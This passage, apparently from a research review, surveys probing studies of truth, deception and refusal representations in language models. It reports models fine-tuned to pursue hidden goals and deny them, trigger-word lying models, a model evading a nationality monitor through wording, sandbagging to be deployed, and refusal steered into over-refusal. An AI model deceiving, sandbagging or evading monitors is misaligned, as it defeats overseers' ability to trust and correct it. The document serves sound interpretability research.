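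Other failures did not go away with depth. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on a similar two-city task, which the model can solve without counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements.

But a probe can also succeed without detecting truth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used a classifier to predict whether Marks and Tegmark's statements were true from their letters and words alone, without any network. It was right 97 to 99 per cent of the time on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe's success on those statements is little evidence that it detects truth. When both were trained on the number statements and tested on translations from Spanish, the text-only classifier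 was at chance and the published probes were 97 per cent accurate, so wording can't explain the probes' transfer.

### Five types of truth and two odd types of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides were right. In their view, a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with five types of statement:

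- **definitional**, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- **empirical**, such as the boiling point of water;
- **logical**, such as an inference from two premises;
- **fictional**, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
- **ethical**, where the model judges whether an action is wrong.

They added two unusual types of lie. For sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, they first asked the model multiple-choice science questions without context. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its own answer to the user's. The honest cases had the same question and biography, but the user preferred the answer the model had already given.

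For expectation-inverted lies, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements then did what the user asked, so Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies. This separates factual falsehood from going against the user's expectations.

Probes trained and tested on the same type reached an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five ordinary types also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual ones. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types, as expected if they partly tracked factual truth with the sign reversed. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types together, it did about as well on each as the best single-type probe.

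They infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one type fails to find it. The joint probe doesn't provide enough support for the first claim, but the point about failure is sound, and a simpler experiment shows it especially clearly.

### What failed and successful transfer can show

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit. The model should tell the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts can't distinguish them. With a rival they are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer will look like a truth probe that has failed.

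In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards and lied to every rival, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 at the same layer, so the true value of the bit was still present there, although this second probe may only have read a copy of it from the prompt. Failed transfer is therefore not evidence that two cases lack a common property, since the training examples may not have distinguished that property from others.

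The success of a joint probe is also ambiguous, because the probe can look like a general truth detector even when the types of falsehood it covers have nothing in common. Suppose there are seven such types, each with its own direction, perpendicular to the others, along which true and false statements differ by ten standard deviations. A probe for one type will be at chance on the other six. If a joint probe adds the seven directions together, the gap for each type stays the same while the noise grows by a factor of √7, which leaves a gap of 3.8 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.996.

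Ying and colleagues' five ordinary types can't be like this, because probes transfer between them, but sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies could be. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a superposition of specific ones.

A better test is to train a probe on several types and try it on one left out of training. Al Zami and colleagues did this on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, most of them made up of lies the model had produced itself. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Training on varied data does seem to help probes detect something that different lies share. But variety doesn't always help. When Al Zami and colleagues built directions from role-play instead, pooling all ten groups of questions gave 0.881, compared with 0.911 for the best single group.

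### Why some probes transfer

In Ying and colleagues' data, the cosine between two probes' directions was close to zero for most pairs of types, even pairs with nearly perfect transfer, such as definitional and empirical truth. The model's activations have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions, so two probes can differ greatly along the rest and still classify real statements the same way.

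The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this. If *u* and *w* are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, it is

cos_Σ(*u*, *w*) = *u*ᵀΣ*w* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* × *w*ᵀΣ*w*).

Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another. The directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they look like opposites. Their Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98, because they differ only along the axis where activations barely vary.

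Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between a probe and one trained on the test type predicted the first probe's AUROC with an *R*² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) later proved why in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's mean scores for true and false statements, in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed within two equally large classes, then AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe trained on the test type separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to *s*/√(4 + *s*²).

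| Gap *s* | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both quantities level off as the gap grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The relation held across three language models, several layers and 24 datasets, some of them unrelated to truth. It weakens if one class is much larger than the other, or if the reference probe is just the difference between the class averages. Al Zami and colleagues found a weaker relation for their role-play directions, with an *R*² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary cosine.

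This explanation is limited because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes already classifies the data almost perfectly, so a probe that agrees with it will also do well. The result does show that nearly perpendicular probes are poor evidence for separate notions of truth, which removes one of the main arguments for them, but it can't show whether the scores agree because of one shared property or several.

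### Erasing directions

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues removed information from the activations and checked what was left. They began by training a probe on all types together. If *v* is its direction, with length one, then replacing each activation *x* with

*x* − (*v·x*)*v*

removes everything along it. They trained a new probe on the result, removed its direction too, and repeated this several times. Each of the first five directions worked well across all types. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on lies about insider trading.

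Next they removed directions shared by smaller groups of types, and finally they trained probes on each type separately. Most of the resulting directions classified their own type well but were close to chance on the others.

To look for directions of intermediate generality, they used LEACE, which removes whatever a linear probe could use to classify one type of truth while changing the activations as little as possible. Suppose they erase definitional truth and retrain a probe on empirical statements. If the probe no longer works on fictional statements, whatever empirical and fictional truth had in common was also part of definitional truth. If it still works, the two types share something that definitional truth lacks. Both outcomes occurred, depending on the types involved. In every case, the retrained probes still classified their own type almost perfectly.

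Ying and colleagues also fitted a model that divides the activation space into parts used by different groups of types. It assigned the most space to parts shared by three to six types. However, the fit penalised total space, which favours shared parts because each can account for several results.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also found that no single direction contains all the information a probe can use to detect lies. After repeated removal of directions, AUROC on one set of lies was still 0.74 at one depth and 0.82 at another, compared with 0.76 and 0.84 for an ordinary probe.

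It is less certain whether the specific directions represent types of truth. A language model wrote most of the statements, and it may have worded false definitions differently from false claims about novels. A direction could track these differences in wording rather than truth and still classify new statements from the same source very well. Garg's text-only classifier would be a useful control.

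A general truth direction would be easier to accept if something in training explained it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a possible mechanism in a simplified model that reads one factual statement and then completes a second. An internal vector is shorter when the first statement is true, so when the network rescales its vectors, as most language models do, it becomes more confident about the second. A linear truth direction appears as a by-product. This resembles Boyd's account of a natural kind as a cluster of properties that a mechanism keeps together. But the mechanism favours tracking whether a text is reliable about facts, and it gives no obvious reason for sycophantic lies to use the same direction.

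### Steering and further training

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect what a model does. They steered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability it gave the right answer to the probability it gave a wrong answer of the same kind. Specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average (a change of +0.05 in its logarithm), while the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent (−0.07).

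The effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions because most of them came from datasets of facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. The result supports the narrower claim that directions fitted to facts steer answers about facts better. It is also some evidence that these directions reflect more than habits of wording.

In Jayabahu's game, the direction that recovered the secret bit perfectly was much less useful for steering. Steering with it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. A direction that fails at steering may still mark something real, because a category can support prediction without providing a means of control.

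The relation between types also changes with training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. In the base versions of both Llama models, probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. After post-training, they scored 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one. Qwen models showed a similar shift, but only when Ying and colleagues constrained the probes more strongly.

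They suggest that this may be why assistants are more sycophantic than base models, though the shift could equally be a result of the sycophancy or a side effect of something else. In any case, the subject matter doesn't determine how much sycophantic lies have in common with other falsehoods. An auditor who tests a truth probe on a base model can't assume that it will detect the same lies in the assistant.

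### The Rift study

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much broader transfer. The study started with small GPT-2 models trained to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger word appeared and the right one otherwise. A control model had learned only the wrong answers, so it was wrong without having learned the truth. Nyoma measured the share of variation in each model's activations that fell outside their eight strongest directions. It was 0.165 for the lying model and 0.077 for the control, even though both gave the same wrong answers.

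Nyoma asked an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about facts in geography, science and history, and used a role-play prompt to make it lie about the same facts. A linear probe trained on lies in any one subject had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two. Nyoma warns that the probe may have recognised the prompt template rather than lying, because every lie followed the same role-play template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions.

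To compare different families of models, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities with the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which gives models of different sizes a common format. Probes trained on one of three families scored 0.933 on average on the other two. The average was 0.821 when the lies also came from a different prompt, a game in which the model had to bluff.

Changing the prompt helps, but both prompts still tell the model to say something false, so a probe could be detecting the instruction. Jayabahu trained probes to detect deceptive instructions and applied them to inserted replies that didn't state any answer, and the probes still distinguished the instructions. Prompt length is another possible confound. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the lying ones, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed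 or reversed. Nyoma leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved because the padding itself seems to have affected that model unusually strongly.

The steering results also suggest that the "lying" direction reflects the template. When Nyoma added the direction to honest runs, the model didn't give a plausible false answer to any of eight questions. At high enough strengths, it began to write something like fiction, renaming Everest "Snowfall". Subtracting the direction from lying runs never restored the true answers.

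Al Zami and colleagues tested lie detection on 190 replies from Llama-3.3-70B that all read "I do not know the answer," so the wording could not distinguish lies from honest replies. Of these, 78 were lies, because the model could answer the question. Their best role-play direction scored 0.916 when transferred between datasets but only 0.721 on these replies, no better than the best random directions. A direction built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer scored 0.793. This result isn't conclusive, because the lies and the honest replies were responses to different questions.

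A common property may therefore exist even when transfer fails, and successful transfer could reflect several properties or the wrong one. Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted statements are a more demanding test than Nyoma's in one respect, because the true and false statements follow the same instruction.

### Generality and degree

In the spectrum Ying and colleagues describe, directions differ in how many types of statement they cover. This is separate from whether a model represents truth itself by degrees. For example, a direction that covers only chemistry could have two sharply separate states, and one that covers every subject could vary smoothly with the model's confidence.

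The available data can't settle this, because nearly all the statements are plainly true or false. Poulis and colleagues found that activations for simple facts form two clearly separate clusters, but the lack of intermediate cases could explain the gap, as in the autism studies. A linear probe's high score is no better evidence of a distinct class.

Some evidence also suggests that two classes are too few. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the label "neither" to "true" and "false". A model that has never come across a claim may represent it as neither. This could matter because Vicidomini found that a single direction separated true from false at 0.938 for common facts, but only at 0.792 for a collection in which the model could reproduce about a third of the facts. Unfamiliar statements might lie between the two clusters, or they might form a third.

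A researcher could test this with statements that are wrong by different amounts. France has about 68 million inhabitants, so she could give the model the same sentence with 68, 66, 60, 40 and 10 million, and do the same for many other quantities. If the score along a truth direction fell steadily as the figures got worse, the model would be representing accuracy by degrees. A sudden drop would suggest a boundary, and its position would show how large an error can be before the score drops. She would have to test general and specific directions separately, since one could be graded and the other sharp.

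## Deception

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. A car dealer can truthfully tell a buyer that a garage replaced the gearbox last year, without adding that the new one is failing too. The buyer then believes the gearbox is sound, although the dealer said nothing false. The detector would also flag false sentences in novels, even though novelists aren't deceiving their readers.

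*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. A model that misremembers a date doesn't meet this definition, and neither does one that knowingly writes a false sentence because the user asked for an example. Role-play is harder to classify because whether it deceives depends on the audience. Theatregoers know that an actor who claims to be a king is performing, but a chatbot that plays a doctor might well deceive a user who thinks it is a real doctor.

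*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly separates strategic deception, which requires a goal, from behavioural deception, in which the output misleads people regardless of what produced it. Either can involve fabrication, omission, or misleadingly framed true statements. A fake citation could therefore be either kind, but a false promise can only be strategic because it misrepresents what the speaker intends to do.

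### Three levels of deception

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals, which the psychologists Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson introduced in 1986.

| Level | Animal | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: the misleading signal is always present | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator produces pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones |
| Conditioned: a cue triggers the behaviour | An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened | A chat model gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, because researchers trained it to |
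| Tactical: the behaviour depends on what the target will believe | Some primates and members of the crow family mislead rivals in sophisticated ways | A model does badly on a test because it has reasoned that a low score will get it deployed |

The original scale divided conditioned deception into innate and learned behaviour. Smith and colleagues merge the two because a language model has no obvious counterpart to this division.

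A researcher has to change what the target believes to tell conditioned deception from tactical deception. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely.

The same doubt arises with a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It could have been planning to fool the monitor or have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

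Conditioned and tactical deception could differ in degree rather than being separate levels. A dog might give up a deception when its owner scolds it, but ignore whether the owner saw it go out five minutes ago. A researcher could test models by writing twenty versions of one scenario, each changing what the listener knows, and counting how often a model adjusts as a deceiver would need to. A model acting purely by reflex would score 0, and one that always adjusted correctly would score 20. If most models scored near either end, the levels would be distinct, perhaps because a network needs some general ability to represent other people's beliefs before it can pass any of the versions. Smith and colleagues chose clear cases to illustrate the levels, so their examples can't show how common intermediate cases are.

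### What a label presupposes

Testing a deception detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have them, because calling an example deceptive means attributing both a belief and a goal to the model.

They follow Dennett's pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps us predict what it does. Any two of a system's beliefs, goals and actions help to predict the third. Animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can often work out what they believe from how they act. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. In ordinary conversation, its only actions are further statements, so nothing it does can show which of two contradictory statements it believes.

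In one test, the user asks a model a multiple-choice question about viruses and adds that a correct answer will help them build a bioweapon. Suppose the right answer is B and the model says C. It may believe C and want to help, believe B and want to thwart the attack, or believe B and have taken the request for a single letter as an instruction about how to refuse. Follow-up questions can rule out some of these explanations, but perhaps not all. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model's beliefs and goals can be underdetermined, as a person's can. If someone says they left their keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket.

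Answer C is a complete lie on one interpretation and not a lie on another. This differs from a blurred boundary, where a case such as a half-truth falls somewhere between honesty and lying.

Smith and colleagues found three versions of the problem in existing tests. The first is that apparent strategy may be reflex, as with the loan summaries. The second is role-play. In MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays an agent who guards secret documents and must answer the President's questions about a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a thriller, describing its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins before assuring the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.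 They didn't ask directly whether the prompts were realistic because the question might have suggested that they weren't. The third version appeared in the bioweapon test, where Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan, which makes it doubtful that the model was trying to deceive.

The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to give up this identity. Models playing characters in MASK nearly always stopped when told "You can stop roleplaying now". "Pretend you are Qwen" also had a weaker effect than "You are Qwen", so obedience to the prompt probably doesn't explain the difference. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

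Researchers can settle such cases by definition, but what counts as a lie then depends on their purposes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and 13 other characters with false beliefs. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users see the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it. When they placed true and false answers under the same character's prompt, many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to distinguish the true answers from the false ones.

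Some of these probes were apparently detecting obedience. In one test, the prompt asked for a sum and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the formatting instruction. Two similar tests set truth against how likely the wording was and against what a character believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests, but a new probe trained on more varied data passed them all.

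### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think that each helps but none solves the problem. The most popular is to ignore the model's intentions and look for statements it believes to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on such "knowing falsehoods", mostly in conversations where the text shows what the model knows. They then tested the probes on eight models that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 for five models and was 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the other three.

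One of these models promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaved normally towards users of the free service, and it denied having this goal to both groups. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users, in which case its denial to them would be sincere, while the same denial to business customers would be a lie.

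A falsehood detector would still miss the car dealer's deception. It might also miss a speaker who says whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and applying the detector to its answers. This could catch the dealer if the buyer asks whether the new gearbox works.

Another workaround is to label examples by the model's written reasoning, since current models usually can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest. A probe that detects only deceptive language would score perfectly on these labels, and nobody could tell from its score that it misses unwritten deception.

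Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a belief and lie about it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked at seven families of models trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the response without holding a belief about the sky's color. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models that reason explicitly about the hidden belief. One believes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form *allée* when it translates the user's sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

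Detectors based on activations or answer probabilities did much worse on these models. Their median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.50–0.65 (chance is 0.5). A language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. They acknowledge that the method is circular, because confirming a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can detect in some setting.

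The low scores were partly due to the probes, since Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the same group's models and did much better with larger and more varied training data. The scores therefore don't show that these lies have nothing in common with prompted ones.

Another option is to study deception that nobody asked for. *The Point of No Return* (2026) places reasoning models in five situations with an incentive to deceive someone, such as advising an investor while earning commission on some of the products. No prompt tells the model to deceive, and the labels record whether it did. This removes the instruction, but the incentive still belongs to the scenario, and the adviser is also a role. A label would have to establish whether the model itself wants the commission.

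The last option is to train detectors on simple cases and hope that they work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues think this could well succeed, but they argue that nobody could show that it had without examples confidently identified as strategic deception.

The labelling problem makes strategic deception hard, but not impossible, to test as a kind. Researchers could try taxometrics, which Meehl developed for a category without confidently identified examples. Suitable indicators might be how much a model adjusts to what the listener knows, what its written reasoning says, and whether it later acts on the belief it denied. If these agreed across many varied cases, they would support the category even though no single label was certain.

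### From an intention to a mechanism

Even if researchers agreed on the labels, a detector that reads activations would still need something to detect. The claim "it intends to deceive" could relate to the network's mechanisms in several ways.

- **Simple correspondence.** One direction or latent is active whenever the model deceives.
- **Composition.** Deceiving someone requires several abilities, such as predicting what the listener will believe, keeping track of one's own situation, pursuing a goal over many steps and concealing one's reasoning. Each may have its own mechanism. None of these mechanisms would be specific to deception, since a good teacher also predicts what pupils will believe.
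- **Redundancy.** The network deceives in several different ways, depending on the topic or the wording, and each way uses a different mechanism.
- **No local counterpart.** The pattern exists only in the behaviour of the whole system, as with a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack although no part of it represents that attack.

Smith and colleagues expect by default that reflexive deception has separate mechanisms for separate cases. They doubt that language models work much like a chess search, but mention chess search as proof that regular behaviour doesn't require a shared cause.

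When researchers debated this question online, one critic objected that partial correspondences are useful too. Interpretability tools can sometimes detect that a model represents one thing and outputs another, and even locating a state in one half of a network would be progress. The critic also saw no reason to wait for a general theory of intentions before working on particular ones.

The researchers who had raised the question largely agreed and conceded that they had sometimes put it too strongly, but replied that finding a mechanism for one intention doesn't guarantee that the next will have one, or that anyone will find it before models can deceive effectively. They wanted some research plans that don't rely on simple correspondences. A supervised probe needs no theory of the mechanism, but someone still has to decide which examples count as deception.

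### One probe or many

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested whether one direction can detect every type of deception. They gave Gemma-2-9B the same fact, presented as its own reply, once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to deceive, and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. The probe didn't get the last five tokens of the reply, so it couldn't use how the sentence ended.

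They trained 2,000 such probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7 per cent, the facts 2.5 per cent and the choice of tokens 0.6 per cent. In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0 per cent.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, not the content of the statement. The result does suggest that the subject matter of the facts hardly matters, but the paired examples differ only in their prompts, so a probe could be detecting the instruction. Jayabahu found that probes trained this way did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied. Natarajan and colleagues tried only three layers, and including very early ones might have made the choice of layer look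 more important.

They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception from a psychological taxonomy, including bluffs, white lies and forgeries, and compared the probes on ten datasets. A probe with a general prompt about honesty had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using a small separate sample, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

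The last figure is too high, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner after seeing its score. If 16 probes are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 0.03, the highest score will on average be about 0.05 above the true value. They checked for this by choosing a winner on one half of each dataset and testing it on the other. The winner came first again in 45 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. So luck doesn't explain most of the advantage, but a probe could win consistently for some reason other than matching the type of deception.

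To test whether each probe matched its type, they had a model generate examples of all 16 types. The probe for a type was among the best three on that type's examples in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the general probe in 12. This supports some specialisation, but many of the probes did well on the examples of evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which points to a shared signal.

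The probes also grouped differently from the taxonomy. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. The probes for bluffs, concealment and overt lies formed a looser group, and the counterfeit probe belonged to neither group. If this model has several natural kinds of deception, they don't match the types psychologists have named.

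*Beyond Liars' Bench* found that probes trained on ordinary lies transferred even worse to cases where a model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge. Their AUROC was mostly 0.12 to 0.16, so they usually ranked the lies as more honest than truthful answers. The paper interprets this as an inverted representation of deception. Another explanation could be that the probes had learned to detect misbehaviour, which would also reverse the ranking because the lies here are the cautious answers.

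### Lies with and without instructions

Most training examples of deception come from models instructed to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these with cases in which Llama-3.1-70B had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Another language model classified each uninstructed reply as honest, a fabrication or an omission.

While the model was replying, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against about 0.011 for random directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception, and the best result for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.89. However, a probe trained on instructed examples could not reliably identify the type of spontaneous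 deception. It correctly classified only 16 per cent of the fabrications and 39 per cent of the omissions, but nearly all the honest replies.

The directions that worked best for steering, however, came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could hardly detect spontaneous deception. At that token, the instructed and spontaneous directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.052 and 0.008, yet each could make the model more or less deceptive in the other setting. On prompts with only an incentive to deceive, the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, and the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction had the stronger effect.

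So the two settings have something in common, but the signal that best reveals deception isn't the one that best controls it. The steering results also need some caution. Subtracting the instructed direction turned about 97 per cent of a small set of fabricated answers into honest ones, but random directions did the same for 35 per cent. Luikham also studied only one model, using invented scenarios.

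### Latents labelled "deception"

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a hostile faction. Each model received a transcript of six rounds, was told it was the secret leader, and had to tell the other players which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once, though there were as few as two trials per model.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined SAE latents whose automatic labels mentioned deception. In Gemma, latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. The only related latent that was reliably active had a label about secrecy. In Llama 3.3 70B, they strengthened and weakened more than 100 deception-related latents, and none of these changes stopped the lying. Applying the same method to a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning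 bananas.

These tests were preliminary, but the result has a simple explanation. Labels such as "betrayal" are based on the passages that activate a latent, which are probably mostly stories and news reports, so the latent can represent deception as a topic without helping to produce it. If it doesn't activate when the model lies, the label is therefore at fault, and the network may still have a mechanism for deception.

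Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, found latents that affected behaviour. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what part of a layer computes from its input, so researchers can trace how one latent influences another. In the small model Qwen3-4B, they identified 112 latents related to deception, and the ten most common formed a connected network. Weakening these ten made the model reveal a secret word in every case where it had been hiding it. Weakening only the two with the most connections to the others, which represented obscuring information and secrets, also worked in every case, compared with 46 per cent of cases for other pairs from the ten.

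Lim and colleagues' latents look like a property cluster held together by a mechanism, as Boyd's account of kinds requires, but they are better evidence for a mechanism of confidentiality than for one of deception. Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information because of an explicit instruction. In their example, the prompt contains a word and an instruction to keep it hidden, and the user then asks for it. A bank clerk who won't read out a customer's password isn't deceiving anybody. The method also guaranteed some connection and some effect, because they found the latents by tracing connections from words such as "private" and "hidden" and kept those that changed the outcome when steered. A mechanism of confidentiality would also fit the one active latent in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game.

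### One kind, several kinds or a human category

The best evidence that deception is one kind is that lie-detecting probes transfer broadly. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes detected lies about hidden goals after training mostly on ordinary contradictions, and Nyoma found that a probe trained on English lies worked perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But these results concern knowingly false statements, and Nyoma's model lied only when instructed to. They don't show that the network represents an attempt to change what somebody believes.

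A family of kinds fits the experiments better. Natarajan and colleagues' groups of probes and Luikham's partly shared directions both suggest mechanisms that overlap but are not identical, much as truth directions differ in how general they are. The number of kinds in the family is uncertain, because clustering always produces groups and the prompts may have created some of the differences.

Strategic deception may be a human category with no single counterpart inside a model. It depends on how the speaker's goal, the statement and the listener's beliefs are related, and a network could compute each of these separately. The category still wouldn't be arbitrary, because it supports predictions about behaviour. If a model changes its story when a listener becomes suspicious, we can expect it to do so with other listeners and other questions.

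An experiment could separate the three readings by varying falsehood and misleading effect independently. In the car example, the dealer could tell a falsehood to a buyer who believes it, a falsehood to a buyer who already knows the facts, a truth that misleads the buyer, or a truth that informs them. A probe for falsehood should separate the false statements from the true ones, whatever the buyer believes. A probe for deception should pick out the two cases in which the buyer is misled, including the one where the dealer's statement is true. The researcher would first have to confirm that the model changes what it says when the buyer knows more, and then repeat the test with investments, job interviews and card games. If one direction worked in every setting, deception would look like a single kind. If each setting needed its own direction, it would look like a family. If only falsehood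 could be detected, but the model still adapted to what each buyer knew, the human category would describe the model's behaviour better than any single unit did.

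## Refusal

Refusal is a better candidate than deception for a behaviour that corresponds to one internal direction, because researchers can usually recognise a refusal from the text of a reply, without deciding what the model believes or wants. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) seemed to identify such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The direction was the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, and it controlled whether the model refused. Strengthening it made one model decline to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

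Arditi and colleagues warned that the refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. They gave models harmless instructions followed by a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

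In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that a model that answers "No" to a question has not refused to answer it. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may mainly produce the words models use when they refuse, and left open whether models represent the act of declining itself.

More than one direction affects refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cone of such directions, which contains every positively weighted mixture of its basic directions.

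### Eleven sets of requests

All this work concerned refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of requests on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sets fall into four groups:

- **Safety and content policy:** six sets, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice.
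- **Capability limits:** "unsupported" requests for things the model can't do, and "humanizing" requests that treat it as a person.
- **Underspecification:** "incomplete" and "indeterminate" requests, which are too unclear to answer.
- **Over-refusal:** requests from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.

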